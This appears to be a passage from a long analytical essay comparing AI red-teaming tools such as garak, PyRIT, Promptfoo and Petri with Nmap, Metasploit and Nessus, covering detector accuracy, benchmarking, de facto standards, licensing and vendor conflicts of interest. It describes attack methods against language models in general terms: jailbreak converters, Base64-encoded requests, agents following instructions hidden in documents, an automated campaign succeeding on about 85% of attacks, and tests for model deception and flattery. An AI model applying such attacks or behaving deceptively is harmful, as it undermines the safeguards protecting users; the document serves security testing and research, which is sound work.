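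garak's developers have begun to measure their detectors as well. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they compare detectors with replies that people and language models have labelled. They calculate *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and *recall*, the share of real failures that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two. The detector in the invented example has a precision of 126/166, or 76%, and a recall of 63%, which gives an F1 of 0.69. On garak's scale that is "good", even though the detector misses more than a third of the successes. The developers have not yet tested all their detectors this way, and they caution that the score may mean little for those that look for a fixed string.

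### Is garak a benchmark?

Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, a fixed test whose scores let people rank models. Testers choose different probes and settings, so their results should differ. A failure can also matter in one product and not in another, so there is no general scale of harm for ranking models. Derczynski and colleagues' deeper objection is that a benchmark tests for failures someone has already thought of, while a red team should find others. Developers who know the test can also raise their scores without making a model safer against anything else.

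The point about settings is the weakest of these, because anyone comparing two models can use the same settings for both. The objection about known failures applies to garak too, since most of its probes send known attacks and a scan mainly shows which of them work on a given model. The office can use that information, but it could get much the same from a benchmark.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues at Microsoft list running benchmarks among PyRIT's uses. People soon used garak for scoring as well. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025) adds a numerical measure of risk to garak, and NVIDIA itself packages garak as a test in its NeMo Evaluator.

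garak's own developers have since added much of what a benchmark needs. Success rates now come with confidence intervals, for example 45.23% with a range from 40.50% to 50.30%. garak gets the range by drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the rate for each. The range takes account of detector errors only where the developers have measured them. Otherwise garak assumes that the detector is perfect, so a narrow range may surround a wrong number.

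garak also compares each target with other models. The developers test a selection of recent models of different sizes, with no more than two from the same company. According to garak's *Calibration*, the target's *Z-score* shows how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely the models' results spread) its pass rate is above or below their average. A target can do well on this scale and still fail most of the time, if the other models fail even more.

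garak's largest step toward a benchmark is a single score from 1 to 5 for a whole scan, using the method described in *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*. garak grades each pair of probe and detector from 1 to 5 on its pass rate and again on its Z-score, and keeps the lower grade. It then averages the grades for the most important probes and the next most important separately, and gives the first group twice the weight of the second. Both averages are harmonic means, which low grades pull down sharply, so one serious failure still shows among good results. In an invented example, if the first group has grades of 5, 5 and 1 and the second has two 4s, the harmonic means are 2.14 and 4, and the final score is (2 × 2.14 + 4) / 3, or 2.8. With an ordinary average for the first group, the final score would be 3.8.

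Garak's developers say they wanted a score that, like a benchmark's, allows comparisons between systems and between versions of the same system. They also call it a security risk to rely on the score instead of the full report, and they accept that "No garak score is stable over time". A new version of garak will usually give the same target a worse score, so only scores from the same version and settings are comparable. The tool prints a checksum, a short code that differs if two runs are not comparable. In effect, each version of garak is a separate benchmark that the next version replaces. This answers part of the 2024 objection, since model developers cannot tune a model to one fixed set of tests forever.

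Detector errors can still distort a ranking of models. The ranking could be right despite wrong scores if a detector made the same errors on every model, but models phrase their refusals differently, so a detector that looks for certain words will be more accurate on some than on others. In Brokman and colleagues' results, garak's margin of error for the same group of attacks was 26% on Command R and 13% on GPT-4o. The reported success rates were 23% and 11%, a gap of 12 points that is smaller than either margin.

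## What makes an attack tool a de facto standard

NVIDIA presents garak as the industry standard, and people have long said the same of Nmap and Metasploit. These claims are worth checking because the case for publishing Metasploit depends partly on defenders routinely using it.

A formal standard is a specification that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts through a set procedure. A *de facto standard* becomes one through use alone. An attack tool is a de facto standard if other developers build to its formats, trainers and employers assume that people know it, and written testing methods refer to it.

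A tool can be popular without being a de facto standard. If all of a scanner's users could switch to a rival without affecting anyone else, the scanner is merely popular. Switching away from a de facto standard is hard because other programs can't read the new tool's results and new colleagues don't know its commands. People also use the word "standard" as praise. When Rapid7 bought Metasploit, Kerner (2009), in *Open Source Metasploit gets acquired*, wrote that it "sets the standards by which others are judged". That praises Metasploit's quality, but a tool could deserve such praise without anyone depending on it.

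### Nmap and Metasploit

Metasploit became popular quickly. In 2006 Gordon Lyon, Nmap's author, asked subscribers to an Nmap mailing list for their favourite security tools, and 3,243 people replied. He published the results under the name Fyodor in *Top 100 Security Tools* (Fyodor, 2006). Metasploit came fifth, less than three years after its first release, and no other newcomer reached the top 15. In his announcement, *2006 Tool Survey Released* (Fyodor, 2006), he noted that the commercial frameworks Core Impact and Canvas had also entered the list for the first time, while five vulnerability scanners had fallen 46 to 72 places, although Nessus, another scanner, came first. By a later edition, *Top 125 Network Security Tools*, Metasploit had risen to second.

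The respondents were not typical of the security industry. Lyon had recruited them from the Nmap mailing list, so he left out votes for Nmap, and he warned that this audience preferred attack tools to defensive ones. The survey is good evidence that enthusiasts liked Metasploit, but little evidence that anyone's work depended on it. The entry for Netcat, a small program that sends and receives data over a network, is better evidence of that kind of dependence. It came fourth although nobody had maintained the original since 1995. Other developers had written many versions of their own, which suggests that they needed something that worked like Netcat.

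Other programs already used Nmap's results at that time. Fyodor mentions that Amap, a rival tool for recognising network services, could read Nmap's output files. Nmap can save a scan as XML, a structured text format that programs read easily, and Metasploit can import these files into its database. A developer whose program accepts Nmap's files does not need to write a port scanner.

The evidence that Metasploit is a de facto standard is more mixed. Its modules cite vulnerabilities by their numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list older than Metasploit, so in this respect Metasploit follows someone else's standard. The programs that other people have built on top of Metasploit are better evidence that it is a standard itself. There are enough of them that OffSec, a training company, extends its exam rules on Metasploit to other interfaces that use it, such as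 Armitage and Cobalt Strike.

**Training.** SANS, another training company, calls Nmap and Metasploit "industry-standard tools" in the overview of its enterprise penetration testing course. Metasploit was one of the sixteen topics in the penetration testing exam run by GIAC, a certification body, according to Infosec Institute's 2018 guide, *GIAC penetration tester (GPEN) certification*. Beginners can practise on Metasploitable, a deliberately insecure Linux machine that the project provides for free. Courses and exams are only indirect evidence about hiring, although candidates presumably pay for the exams because they expect employers to value them.

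OffSec's best-known exam, for the OSCP+ (Offensive Security Certified Professional) certificate, shows both how ordinary Metasploit has become and why some people distrust it. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines, and another 24 hours to submit a report. They may use Nmap on every machine, but OffSec bans Nessus and similar mass scanners. They may use Metasploit's exploit modules, or its remote-control payload Meterpreter, against only one machine. They may not switch to another machine if the attack fails, or use Metasploit beforehand to check which machine is vulnerable.

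OffSec explains that the exam tests skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, "not in automating the process". The exam rule reflects the old complaint about script kiddies, since someone who could run a ready-made module against all six machines might pass without understanding any of the attacks. The NetSec Focus study guide (2019) has similar priorities and puts Metasploit near the end, long after the sections on buffer overflows and handling public exploits.

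OffSec would hardly need such detailed rules if few candidates used Metasploit. It allows two parts of the tool on every machine: msfvenom, which generates payloads, and the handler, which waits for a payload on the target to connect back. Candidates therefore have to find and adapt most exploits themselves, but they can use Metasploit for the payloads.

OffSec drops the limit in OSEP, a more advanced exam that gives candidates almost 48 hours to get through a simulated corporate network. OffSec permits open-source programs that find or exploit flaws automatically, including Metasploit's community edition, and bans only commercial ones such as Metasploit Pro. It seems to restrict automation mainly for people who haven't yet shown they can work without it.

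Two written methods for penetration testing refer to Nmap and Metasploit without requiring them, so a tester who used other programs could still follow either one. SP 800-115, a technical guide to security testing that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. An appendix lists both tools among the programs on a ready-made CD for testers. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which a group of practitioners began soon afterwards, has seven stages, from the first agreement with the client to the report. Despite its name, PTES is not a formal standard either. It puts the commands for particular tools, including Nmap and Metasploit, in separate technical guidelines.

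### One test from discovery to report

In a test of the office network, the tester first agrees with the owner which machines to attack. Nmap then lists the machines, including the file server, with their open ports and software versions. A vulnerability scanner can start from that list, and it reports that the server's software version has a known flaw and gives the CVE number. The tester searches Metasploit for that number, runs the matching module and gets a command line on the server. The tester might then use Meterpreter to discover that the server also holds the passwords for the office's backups.

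The report draws on the output of all three programs. OffSec's documentation rules for the OSCP+ exam show roughly what it should contain. Candidates must record every command and its output so that a competent reader could repeat the attack, link to any public exploit they used, and explain any changes to it. In the office, the owner looks up the CVE number in the report and installs the corrected version of the server software. The tester can then scan the server again to see whether the flaw is gone.

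This process depends more on the CVE number than on any of the programs. The tester could replace Nmap with another port scanner, or Metasploit with Core Impact, and follow the same steps in the same order.

Nmap and Metasploit seem mostly to have fitted into this way of working rather than created it. Moore wrote Metasploit for colleagues who already broke into networks for clients, and commercial frameworks were on sale before it. The order of the steps is also hard to avoid, since nobody can attack a server before finding it. The tools did change who does the work within each step, since one person's module could spare thousands of testers from repairing the same exploit. SP 800-115 and PTES both came after the tools and may describe some habits that the tools had encouraged, but it is difficult to say which.

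### garak and PyRIT in 2026

Download counts, like those NVIDIA displays on garak's package page, are the easiest measure of a tool's success, but they are weak evidence that it has become a de facto standard. Even an accurate count of users would only measure popularity. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because many companies test software automatically and reinstall every package each time, so one team can account for thousands of downloads.

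Researchers certainly know PyRIT and garak. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) list them among the four most widely adopted frameworks for attacking generative AI, along with Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval, but give no adoption figures. The two Fujitsu studies of detector errors examined garak, but studying a tool is different from relying on it. The 2025 proposal for measuring the operational risk of chatbots goes further by adding its own measure to garak.

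There is less evidence of other developers building to the tools' formats. Dheekonda and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode included some of PyRIT's converters, such as translation and role-play wrappers, in their own system. Reusing these parts does not by itself enable their system to read or write PyRIT's results.

These tools do share a set of categories. Both Dreadnode's system and garak can sort findings by OWASP's list of the main risks for language-model applications. But a label such as "prompt injection" covers thousands of different failures, so it cannot link one tool to the next as the CVE number did in the office test.

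Some courses do teach garak and PyRIT. O'Reilly's *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)*, taught by the security author Omar Santos, covers both along with several other tools. A course on Informa Connect also teaches both, but one of its leaders, Amanda Minnich of Microsoft's AI red team, helped write PyRIT and would be expected to include it. Santos's course is therefore better evidence of outside demand.

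The new professional certificates do not give the tools a similar place. GIAC's exam for AI penetration testers will go on general sale in February 2027. GIAC expects candidates to understand "popular AI tools" but names none, whereas the older exam had a separate topic on Metasploit. The long public syllabus for SANS's *SEC536*, the course that prepares students for the new exam, covers individual jailbreak techniques and names products that students learn to attack, such as Ollama, a program for running language models. It does not mention garak or PyRIT. Students may still use them in the course's 15 labs, although SANS chose to advertise Nmap and Metasploit by name in its course on conventional testing.

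OffSec (2026) organises its course AI-300 by the part of an AI system that the student attacks, such as agents (language models that can operate other software), document search or the supply of training data. It also names no tool. OffSec allows any tool in the exam, with no equivalent of the limit on Metasploit. The scoring rules imply that targets with an AI weakness are worth 75 of the 100 points and conventional targets 25. The pass mark is 75, and candidates have to move from machine to machine through an internal network. Tools that send prompts to a model, such as garak and PyRIT, can therefore cover at most one stage of such a test, and the tester still needs something like Nmap for the rest.

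Written guidance gives garak and PyRIT about the same role that PTES gives Nmap and Metasploit, or a smaller one. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* reviews tools for generative AI separately from tools for older kinds of machine learning, and warns that each covers only some of the threats. Its advice is for readers choosing a tool, so a tester could follow it without using garak. It is garak's developers who have adapted to OWASP, by adopting its categories.

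NVIDIA's use of the term "industry standard" is therefore premature. garak and PyRIT are well known and appear in some courses, but little else depends on them yet. This does not mean they have failed. garak is about three years old, and at that age Metasploit's best credential was fifth place in a poll of enthusiasts. NIST's guide came out two years later.

### Agents that assemble their own attacks

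Dheekonda and colleagues doubt that tools of this kind will keep their place. Dheekonda and Pearce helped write Counterfit, Microsoft's earlier attack tool, and Dheekonda also worked on PyRIT, so they know the design they are criticising. The group calls such tools "library-centric", meaning that the tester has to learn what the library offers, write or configure each attack, and build another if it fails. They argue that this becomes impractical as the number of techniques grows. Their own catalogue has more than 45 attacks and 450 transforms, which change the form of a prompt as PyRIT's converters do. These make over 20,000 possible pairings, and the tester must also choose among some 130 scorers.

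Their alternative is an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. The tester describes what they want to make the target do, and the agent picks an attack, writes a Python script for it, runs the script and summarises the results. The tester can then ask for a different attack on the same target without setting everything up again. The agent also grades each finding by severity and labels it with the relevant categories from OWASP and others.

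To demonstrate the agent, Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave the agent 68 harmful goals and used three kinds of attack and five transforms. It ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 attempts in total, in about three hours, and they wrote no code. They report that about 85% of the attacks succeeded. Because each attack had more than 11 attempts on average, this figure is closer to garak's hit@k than to the chance that a single prompt works.

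The paper's subtitle is "From Weeks to Hours", but nobody did the same job with PyRIT or garak for comparison, and the weeks are the authors' estimate of normal practice. They concede that three hours was enough only because they used a small part of the catalogue, and that a full assessment takes days. They also did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The high success rate does not show that the agent chose well, because Llama Scout may have been so easy to attack that a poor choice would also have worked.

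The scoring is also open to some doubt. The paper prints eight replies that got the maximum score and describes them as complete safety failures. One was supposed to be a finished program for running malicious code past Windows' defences. The printed reply has a few lines that look up an ordinary Windows function, followed by a paragraph claiming that the complete program can evade detection. The authors may have shortened it. If they didn't, the scorer gave full marks for a description of a program that the model never wrote. The paper acknowledges that scorers based on language models make mistakes, and its system lets a person overrule them.

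All three authors work for Dreadnode, and testers need access to the company's platform to use the agent. Dreadnode says it charges only for computing and data storage. It still benefits if customers decide that fixed tools are out of date.

The paper also cites an earlier study in which automated attacks on AI systems succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, across 30 challenges and 1,674 participants. Two of the paper's three authors, Pearce and Landers, also co-wrote that study. The result supports automation in general, but it gives no reason to prefer agents to libraries, because a script built with PyRIT is also automated. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled to begin with.

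The forecast has some support from outside Dreadnode. OffSec bans AI chatbots in its OSCP+ and OSEP exams as a form of outside help, but in its exam for AI red teamers it encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. OffSec evidently expects AI red teamers to direct an AI assistant, whichever attack tools they use.

An agent still needs attacks to choose from, and Dreadnode's uses a library partly taken from PyRIT. Agents may therefore replace the commands that testers type but still run much of the same code. Metasploit's developers are preparing for a similar change with functions that let AI applications operate it. Through an agent, a tester could use PyRIT's converters every day without having learned PyRIT, and courses would have little reason to teach it.

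## What companies did with Metasploit, Nessus and Nmap

Courses, exams and other programs can rely on a free attack tool only as long as someone maintains it. That person or organization is the tool's *steward*. The steward accepts or rejects contributions such as new exploit modules, sets the licence for using and copying the code, and decides what to sell. A steward might sell support, an extended edition, or permission to build the tool into another product.

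Open licences limit these powers. A steward can put new versions under stricter terms but cannot take back a version already released, so anyone can continue from that version as a separate project, called a *fork*. A *permissive* licence such as BSD lets a company put the code into a closed product without contributing anything in return, whereas under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a modified version has to offer its source code on the same terms. The stewards of Metasploit, Nessus and Nmap all had to decide how to treat companies that wanted to profit from their code.

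### Metasploit before the sale

Metasploit 2 had a permissive licence, the Perl Artistic License. While the developers were rewriting the program for version 3.0, a security company released a commercial exploit tool written in the same language as Metasploit 2, with an almost identical list of exploits. Moore, who gives the company the pseudonym "Boondock Corporation", writes that it derived its exploits from Metasploit's modules and that its payload code differed from Metasploit's by only a few bytes. The licence allowed this, but the developers were angry that the company never contributed anything back.

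Metasploit's three core developers hired a lawyer and adopted a more restrictive licence. To make it enforceable, they assigned their copyrights to a new company, Metasploit LLC. The legal work and a trademark application cost about $3,000. Only those three kept the right to build and sell their own versions. Higgins (2008) reports in *Metasploit Hacking Tool Now Open for Licensing* that researchers and in-house testers could use Metasploit, but others could not repackage, redistribute or sell it. Contributors also had to let the company publish their work under any licence it later adopted.

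In early 2008 two of the three left, and Moore had to find new developers. He offered them the BSD licence so they would keep access to their own work even if he changed the terms again. By October 2008, when version 3.2 came out under BSD, he had five core developers and a dozen part-time contributors. The new licence also made another Boondock possible, which Moore accepted because he thought competitors could copy the code but not the brand, the community or the developers' knowledge of the program.

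### Metasploit under Rapid7

Rapid7, which sold a vulnerability scanner called NeXpose, bought Metasploit in October 2009. (The abstract of Moore's paper gives the year as 2008, but the body of the paper and the announcement both point to October 2009.) Moore (2009) wrote on the project's mailing list that Rapid7 had acquired copyrights, trademarks, web domains, training materials and a few smaller projects. Anyone could already use the code for free, so the name and the people were probably worth more to Rapid7 than the copyrights. Moore and another core developer joined the company full-time, and Gray, in *H D Moore sells Metasploit*, reported that Rapid7 would fund five developers in all.

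Rapid7's purchase of Metasploit worried some users. Van de Wiele (2009), in *Re: Metasploit Rising*, a reply to the announcement, feared that people would soon have to pay for "the cool stuff", as with Nessus, and disliked the idea of giving modules to a private company. A commenter quoted in DShield's *Rapid7 purchases Metasploit* pointed out that a security company selling attack tools would be a more attractive target for lawsuits than a volunteer project. A couple of contributors told Moore they were unhappy with a corporation running the project, although Metasploit LLC had already owned it for years.

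Li (2009), Rapid7's product manager, replied to Van de Wiele in the same thread that any company could have taken the code under the BSD licence and returned nothing, whereas Rapid7 was contributing. He was right about the licence, but this was little reassurance, because the licence would also have let Rapid7 build a closed product from volunteers' modules.

Rapid7 promised to keep the framework open source, and it has done so. Moore went further in Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* (2009), saying that if they went commercial, all the features would also go into the open version. But by October 2010 Rapid7 had two paid editions, Express and Pro, with functions that the free framework lacked. Pro, for example, let a team work together on one test and run *social engineering* campaigns, which try to trick a client's staff. Moore told Help Net Security that the exploits and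 payloads were the same in every edition.

Rapid7 eventually stopped offering a free graphical interface for Metasploit. In 2011 it released a free Community edition with the paid product's interface and some of its basic features, according to SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Launches Community Edition of Metasploit Pro*. It ended the Express edition in June 2019 to concentrate on Pro, as it had announced a year earlier (Rapid7, 2018), and withdrew Community the next month. Rapid7's *End of Sale Announced for Metasploit Community* (2019) explains that Community had once been one of the few easy ways to install Metasploit, but that several free packages now did the job. Those packages installed the framework without Community's interface. Users now choose between the free framework and Pro, which had two major updates in 2026.

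Rapid7's contributor counts suggest rapid growth after the sale, but they are hard to compare. Rapid7 (2014) counts 17 people who committed code in 2009 and about 150 who contributed something in 2014. Before the sale, core developers often rewrote outsiders' modules, so the 17 may leave out people whose work was committed under someone else's account. Rapid7's list of 66 contributors for 2025 seems to omit its own staff, so the drop from 150 may be smaller than it appears.

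Moore has also given two different figures for users at the time of the sale. In 2010 he told Help Net Security that about 22,000 internet addresses a month had fetched updates before the sale, and about 120,000 by September 2010. In a tenth-anniversary interview with Rapid7, he recalled about 33,000 users at the sale and 200,000 or 300,000 a month a year or two later. He called this at least a tenfold increase, but those figures give a six- to ninefold one. The 2010 figures are also not a count of people, since a whole office can share one internet address. Still, the number of users clearly rose a great deal.

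Moore writes that more people contributed after the sale than before, and that some casual users became active because the project's future looked safer. But many of the existing developers became less active in daily work, and the gap between the core team and occasional contributors widened as paid staff worked faster. Moore thought the team had done more in three months than it would otherwise have done in a year. The library has kept growing, with 422 new modules in the two years before version 6.5, according to Rapid7.

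Rapid7 can give the framework away because it has other things to sell. Rapid7 (2026) reports revenue of $860 million for 2025 and describes its business as managed security, which means watching customers' systems for attacks and responding to them. The free tool helps to sell the rest, and Metasploit's website offers visitors a trial of Rapid7's vulnerability scanner. Rapid7 also wanted outside contributors. Its vice-president Corey Thomas told Rubens (2009), in *Does Metasploit Have a Future?*, that vulnerability research was "like manna" in this market and that the Metasploit community was the best place to get it. He thought Rapid7's advantage over competitors was its advice on repairs, so it could share the exploits.

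### Nessus and its open fork

Tenable's position was different because the program it gave away was central to its business. Renaud Deraison had co-founded the company in 2002, four years after he released Nessus. As Nmap's author Fyodor reported in *Nessus closes source* (2005), Tenable first tightened the licence on Nessus's plugins. From February 2005 consultants had to fax the company for permission before using Nessus on a client's network. In October Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but no longer under the GPL, and that Tenable would not publish its source code. Nessus 2 would stay open source and get bug fixes, but Nessus 3 was on average twice as fast on local networks.

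Deraison said Tenable closed Nessus's source because the open licence was helping competitors and because "virtually nobody" had contributed to the scanning engine in six years, according to *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005). The second reason concerns only the engine. Greenbone, a German company that later took up the open version, says developers from two firms were by then contributing to Nessus's client tools, mainly with support from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI). Thomas accused Tenable of taking from its community and contributing nothing. But he was selling a rival scanner, and if Deraison was right, Tenable's staff had written nearly all the recent improvements to the engine.

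Closing the code did not quickly drive users away from Nessus, which still came first in Fyodor's 2006 poll. But users of the free plugin feed got new tests after a delay, and by 2009 businesses needed a subscription.

Users were free to fork Nessus 2, but the forks made little progress until companies paid for the work. *GPL Nessus Forks* (Fendley, 2005) found two forks within two weeks of the announcement. Only one, OpenVAS, stayed active, and it did little more than clean up the code in 2006 and 2007. Work picked up after the two firms that had contributed to Nessus's client tools founded Greenbone in late 2008 to build a business on OpenVAS. Greenbone and two other companies deleted several thousand tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible, then began adding new ones.

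Greenbone then had the same problem as Tenable. Other companies sold its scanner and tests as their own, and few of them contributed. In 2017 Greenbone kept the code open but moved test development in-house and left tests for enterprise products out of the free feed. An office that had switched to OpenVAS to keep using an open scanner could still do so, but the free version now found fewer flaws than the paid one. The BSI has since signed a framework contract that lets German federal agencies buy the paid version with its extended feed.

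### Nmap

On the day Tenable closed Nessus's source code, Fyodor wrote that Nmap would not do the same. He funds Nmap by selling licences to companies that want to build it into closed products, while everyone else gets the whole program and its source code for free. The listed one-time fee is $59,980 for companies with no more than 50 employees and $10 million in revenue, and up to $119,980 for large ones. Updates and support cost extra. Hundreds of software vendors have bought a licence.

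This works only if Nmap's public licence stops companies from embedding the program for free, and the licence has become contentious as a result. Fyodor said in 2005 that Nmap had always been under the GPL, but a commenter on Gentoo Linux's bug tracker reviewed the old licences and concluded that the last one without extra conditions dated from 2003. The current Nmap Public Source License adds terms to the GPL. Nmap's developers believe it meets the usual definition of open source but have not had it certified. Fedora Linux rejected version 0.92 of the licence for discriminating against makers of proprietary software, but offered to review later versions.

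At most, ordinary users have some trouble getting Nmap from their usual software supplier. Contributors give up more. The licence includes a contributor agreement, presumably because the project can sell only code that it has the right to license. The project can then earn money from a volunteer's improvement, while the volunteer would have to buy a licence to put Nmap in a closed product.

### Did Rapid7 make Metasploit respectable?

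About a year after the sale, Moore told Help Net Security that Rapid7's presence had "dramatically increased" the acceptance of Metasploit in corporations. He was Rapid7's chief security officer by then, but he may well have been right. Thomas told Rubens that some Rapid7 customers had been unwilling to use Metasploit because nobody offered support for it and many people saw it as a hackers' tool. The project's website had reinforced that image with its logo of a sinister hacker in dark glasses. Rapid7 could provide the missing support itself, and customers who bought a paid edition also got partial support for the free one. Greenfield (2009), who worked for a security company, wrote on the mailing list that he would gladly pay for Metasploit at a reasonable price.

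But penetration testers had accepted Metasploit long before this. It came fifth in the 2006 poll, NIST listed it in its 2008 testing guide, and Gray called it a staple tool of the trade in his report on the sale. Dark Reading noted that Rapid7 already used it in tests for its clients. Its acceptance among professionals probably gave Rapid7 more reason to buy it.

Other things changed at about the same time. The BSD licence had allowed companies to build Metasploit into their own products since 2008. The number of exploits nearly doubled in the year after the sale, which Moore credited to the six developers on the core team and to more contributions from the community. Express could also produce a report for the client. Rapid7 paid for the core team and for Express, but a sponsor without a name that reassured corporations could have done the same. Moore's user figures cannot be used to separate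 the effect of the name from that of a better program. They also count everyone who fetched updates, including criminals, so they are weak evidence about corporations in particular.

Nmap became respectable without being sold to a security company. NIST's guide lists it alongside Metasploit, and in 2019 Moore called it "kind of a gold standard" for port scanning. Nmap was easier to accept, though, because a port scanner does not break into anything. Nessus did not need a closed licence to become widely used. By Deraison's count, 75,000 organisations were using it when Tenable closed the code, although a company already backed it by then.

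Large organisations seem to want a supplier that will sign a contract. Nmap's paying customers get support and indemnification, in which the seller agrees to cover certain legal claims, and German agencies can buy OpenVAS with the manufacturer's support. Rapid7 gave Metasploit's corporate users something similar. This probably made it easier for security teams to get managers to approve the tool, but the exploits remained just as useful to criminals, who could still download them for free. Rubens expected criminals to benefit too if the deal succeeded.

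## AI vendors as maintainers of tools that attack AI models

Rapid7, which bought Metasploit in 2009, does not make the operating systems and file servers that Metasploit attacks, so a new exploit for Windows does not harm the company. By contrast, several companies that own or maintain tools for attacking language models also sell or publish such models. Microsoft maintains PyRIT and sells access to language models and to products built on them, such as Copilot. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, an open tool for testing applications that may well run on OpenAI's own models. NVIDIA maintains garak, publishes its own models, and sells chips to companies that run language models.

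### How the tools reached their present owners

garak began with one academic. According to the Wikipedia article *Garak (software)*, Derczynski wrote it in spring 2023 during a sabbatical at the University of Washington and released it on 13 June under the GPL. The project later switched to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and moved to NVIDIA's GitHub account in November 2024. A month later, the project page that NVIDIA hosted still had Derczynski's personal copyright notice. Rapid7 bought Metasploit's copyrights outright, whereas NVIDIA seems to have taken over garak at first without them.

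Derczynski and colleagues write on garak's website that NVIDIA will continue to back the project, but that garak has no homepage at the company because it is "research-led". NVIDIA packages garak for its NeMo Evaluator and also publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for giving a language model safeguards that can block some of the failures garak finds.

Microsoft has owned Counterfit and PyRIT from the start. About a year after publishing PyRIT, the company built it into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications (Microsoft, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025). A developer picks easy, moderate or difficult attacks, and the service sends them to the application, judges the replies and reports an attack success rate. In November 2025, Microsoft extended the service to agents and added a version that requires no programming (Microsoft, 2025). It can now test, for example,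 whether an agent reveals invented bank details from a simulated database or follows instructions hidden in a document.

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 and had raised $23.6 million, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and integrate it into Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and run agents. The deal was not yet final at that point, but by April Promptfoo's project page described the tool as part of OpenAI. It remains under the MIT licence, which is also permissive. Meta publishes both CyberSecEval and the Llama models.

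Conventional security companies are buying such tools too. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists SPLX as part of Zscaler and reports that CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode, though the sale had not closed by November. These deals are more like Rapid7's purchase of Metasploit, but the buyers are not completely separate from AI vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike contributes data and expertise to NVIDIA's open models. It also reports that NVIDIA expects to acquire Hugging Face, the site from which garak users can load many of the models they test.

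### Stewards with no model to sell

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a testing tool called Inspect in May 2024. Inspect runs many kinds of evaluations, including attacks, and records the results. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

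*inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package record for a September release of Inspect, still lists the UK AI Security Institute as the author. But Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, so the two organisations appear to share the work. A third organisation, the nonprofit Generality Labs, maintains the companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, it accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, but others can host a test themselves and add it to a public register.

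Petri started at the AI company Anthropic, which released it in October 2025. It tests for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests, which overlaps only partly with what garak tests. One language model, the auditor, simulates users and the target model's tools. Another model then scores the conversation.

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted Petri to stay independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would see the results as "neutral and credible". That is close to an admission that Anthropic's ownership cast doubt on the results. Meridian Labs has since released several updates. Petri presumably came with the scenarios Anthropic had written, so the transfer mainly affects later choices about the tool.

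Testers that don't sell models may still depend on companies that do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it built some of its evaluations with an early version of Petri supplied by Anthropic, the model's maker.

### From a free test to a paid service

Companies can give away the first scan of a chatbot and charge for the work that follows. If a free scan shows that an office chatbot reveals confidential documents when a request is encoded in Base64, the office has to repair the chatbot, then retest it whenever someone changes its instructions or replaces the model. Someone also has to judge thousands of replies and keep records for auditors.

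Microsoft charges customers of its AI Red Teaming Agent based on how much they use its Risk and Safety Evaluations, which judge whether an attack succeeded. The service also supplies a language model that Microsoft has trained to write attacks. Testers using the free PyRIT can also have Azure's content filters score the replies, as Microsoft noted when it released the tool. Paying for better judging is sensible because free detectors are often wrong, but customers can't examine a hosted judge as easily as an open-source detector.

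Promptfoo was already part free and part paid before the sale. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, says the free version includes every evaluation feature and supported provider but limits red teaming. Agent Security Index gives the limit as 10,000 probes a month, which probably means individual test messages rather than modules like garak's. OpenAI now also offers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends this service to large companies that need more coordination, review and reporting, and recommends Promptfoo to developers. Customers may not use the managed service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in other people's code without OpenAI's written permission, a condition that the MIT licence does not place on Promptfoo.

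Mozilla runs a programme that pays researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems, and it has published a scanner based on garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes 179 free community probes and six more from that programme. Paying customers also get nearly 500 probes that Mozilla has not yet made public. Greenbone similarly left tests for enterprise products out of OpenVAS's free feed.

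NVIDIA seems to benefit less directly. NVIDIA (2026) recommends garak and, on the same page, argues that open models are easier to audit than a closed service. To run an open model itself, a company needs hardware, which NVIDIA sells. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, two NVIDIA researchers presented AgentBreaker, another open attack tool. SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026) reports their claim that a small open model, trained for the task, cost 75 to 125 times less per run than commercial models. The saving may be real, but the result also suits NVIDIA's interest in selling chips.

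### Would a vendor spare its own models?

The argument that these companies have a conflict of interest is that a company maintaining an attack tool chooses which attacks to include, and earns more if its own models look safe. It will therefore tend to omit attacks that succeed against them, deliberately or not, and the published collection will make its models look safer than they are.

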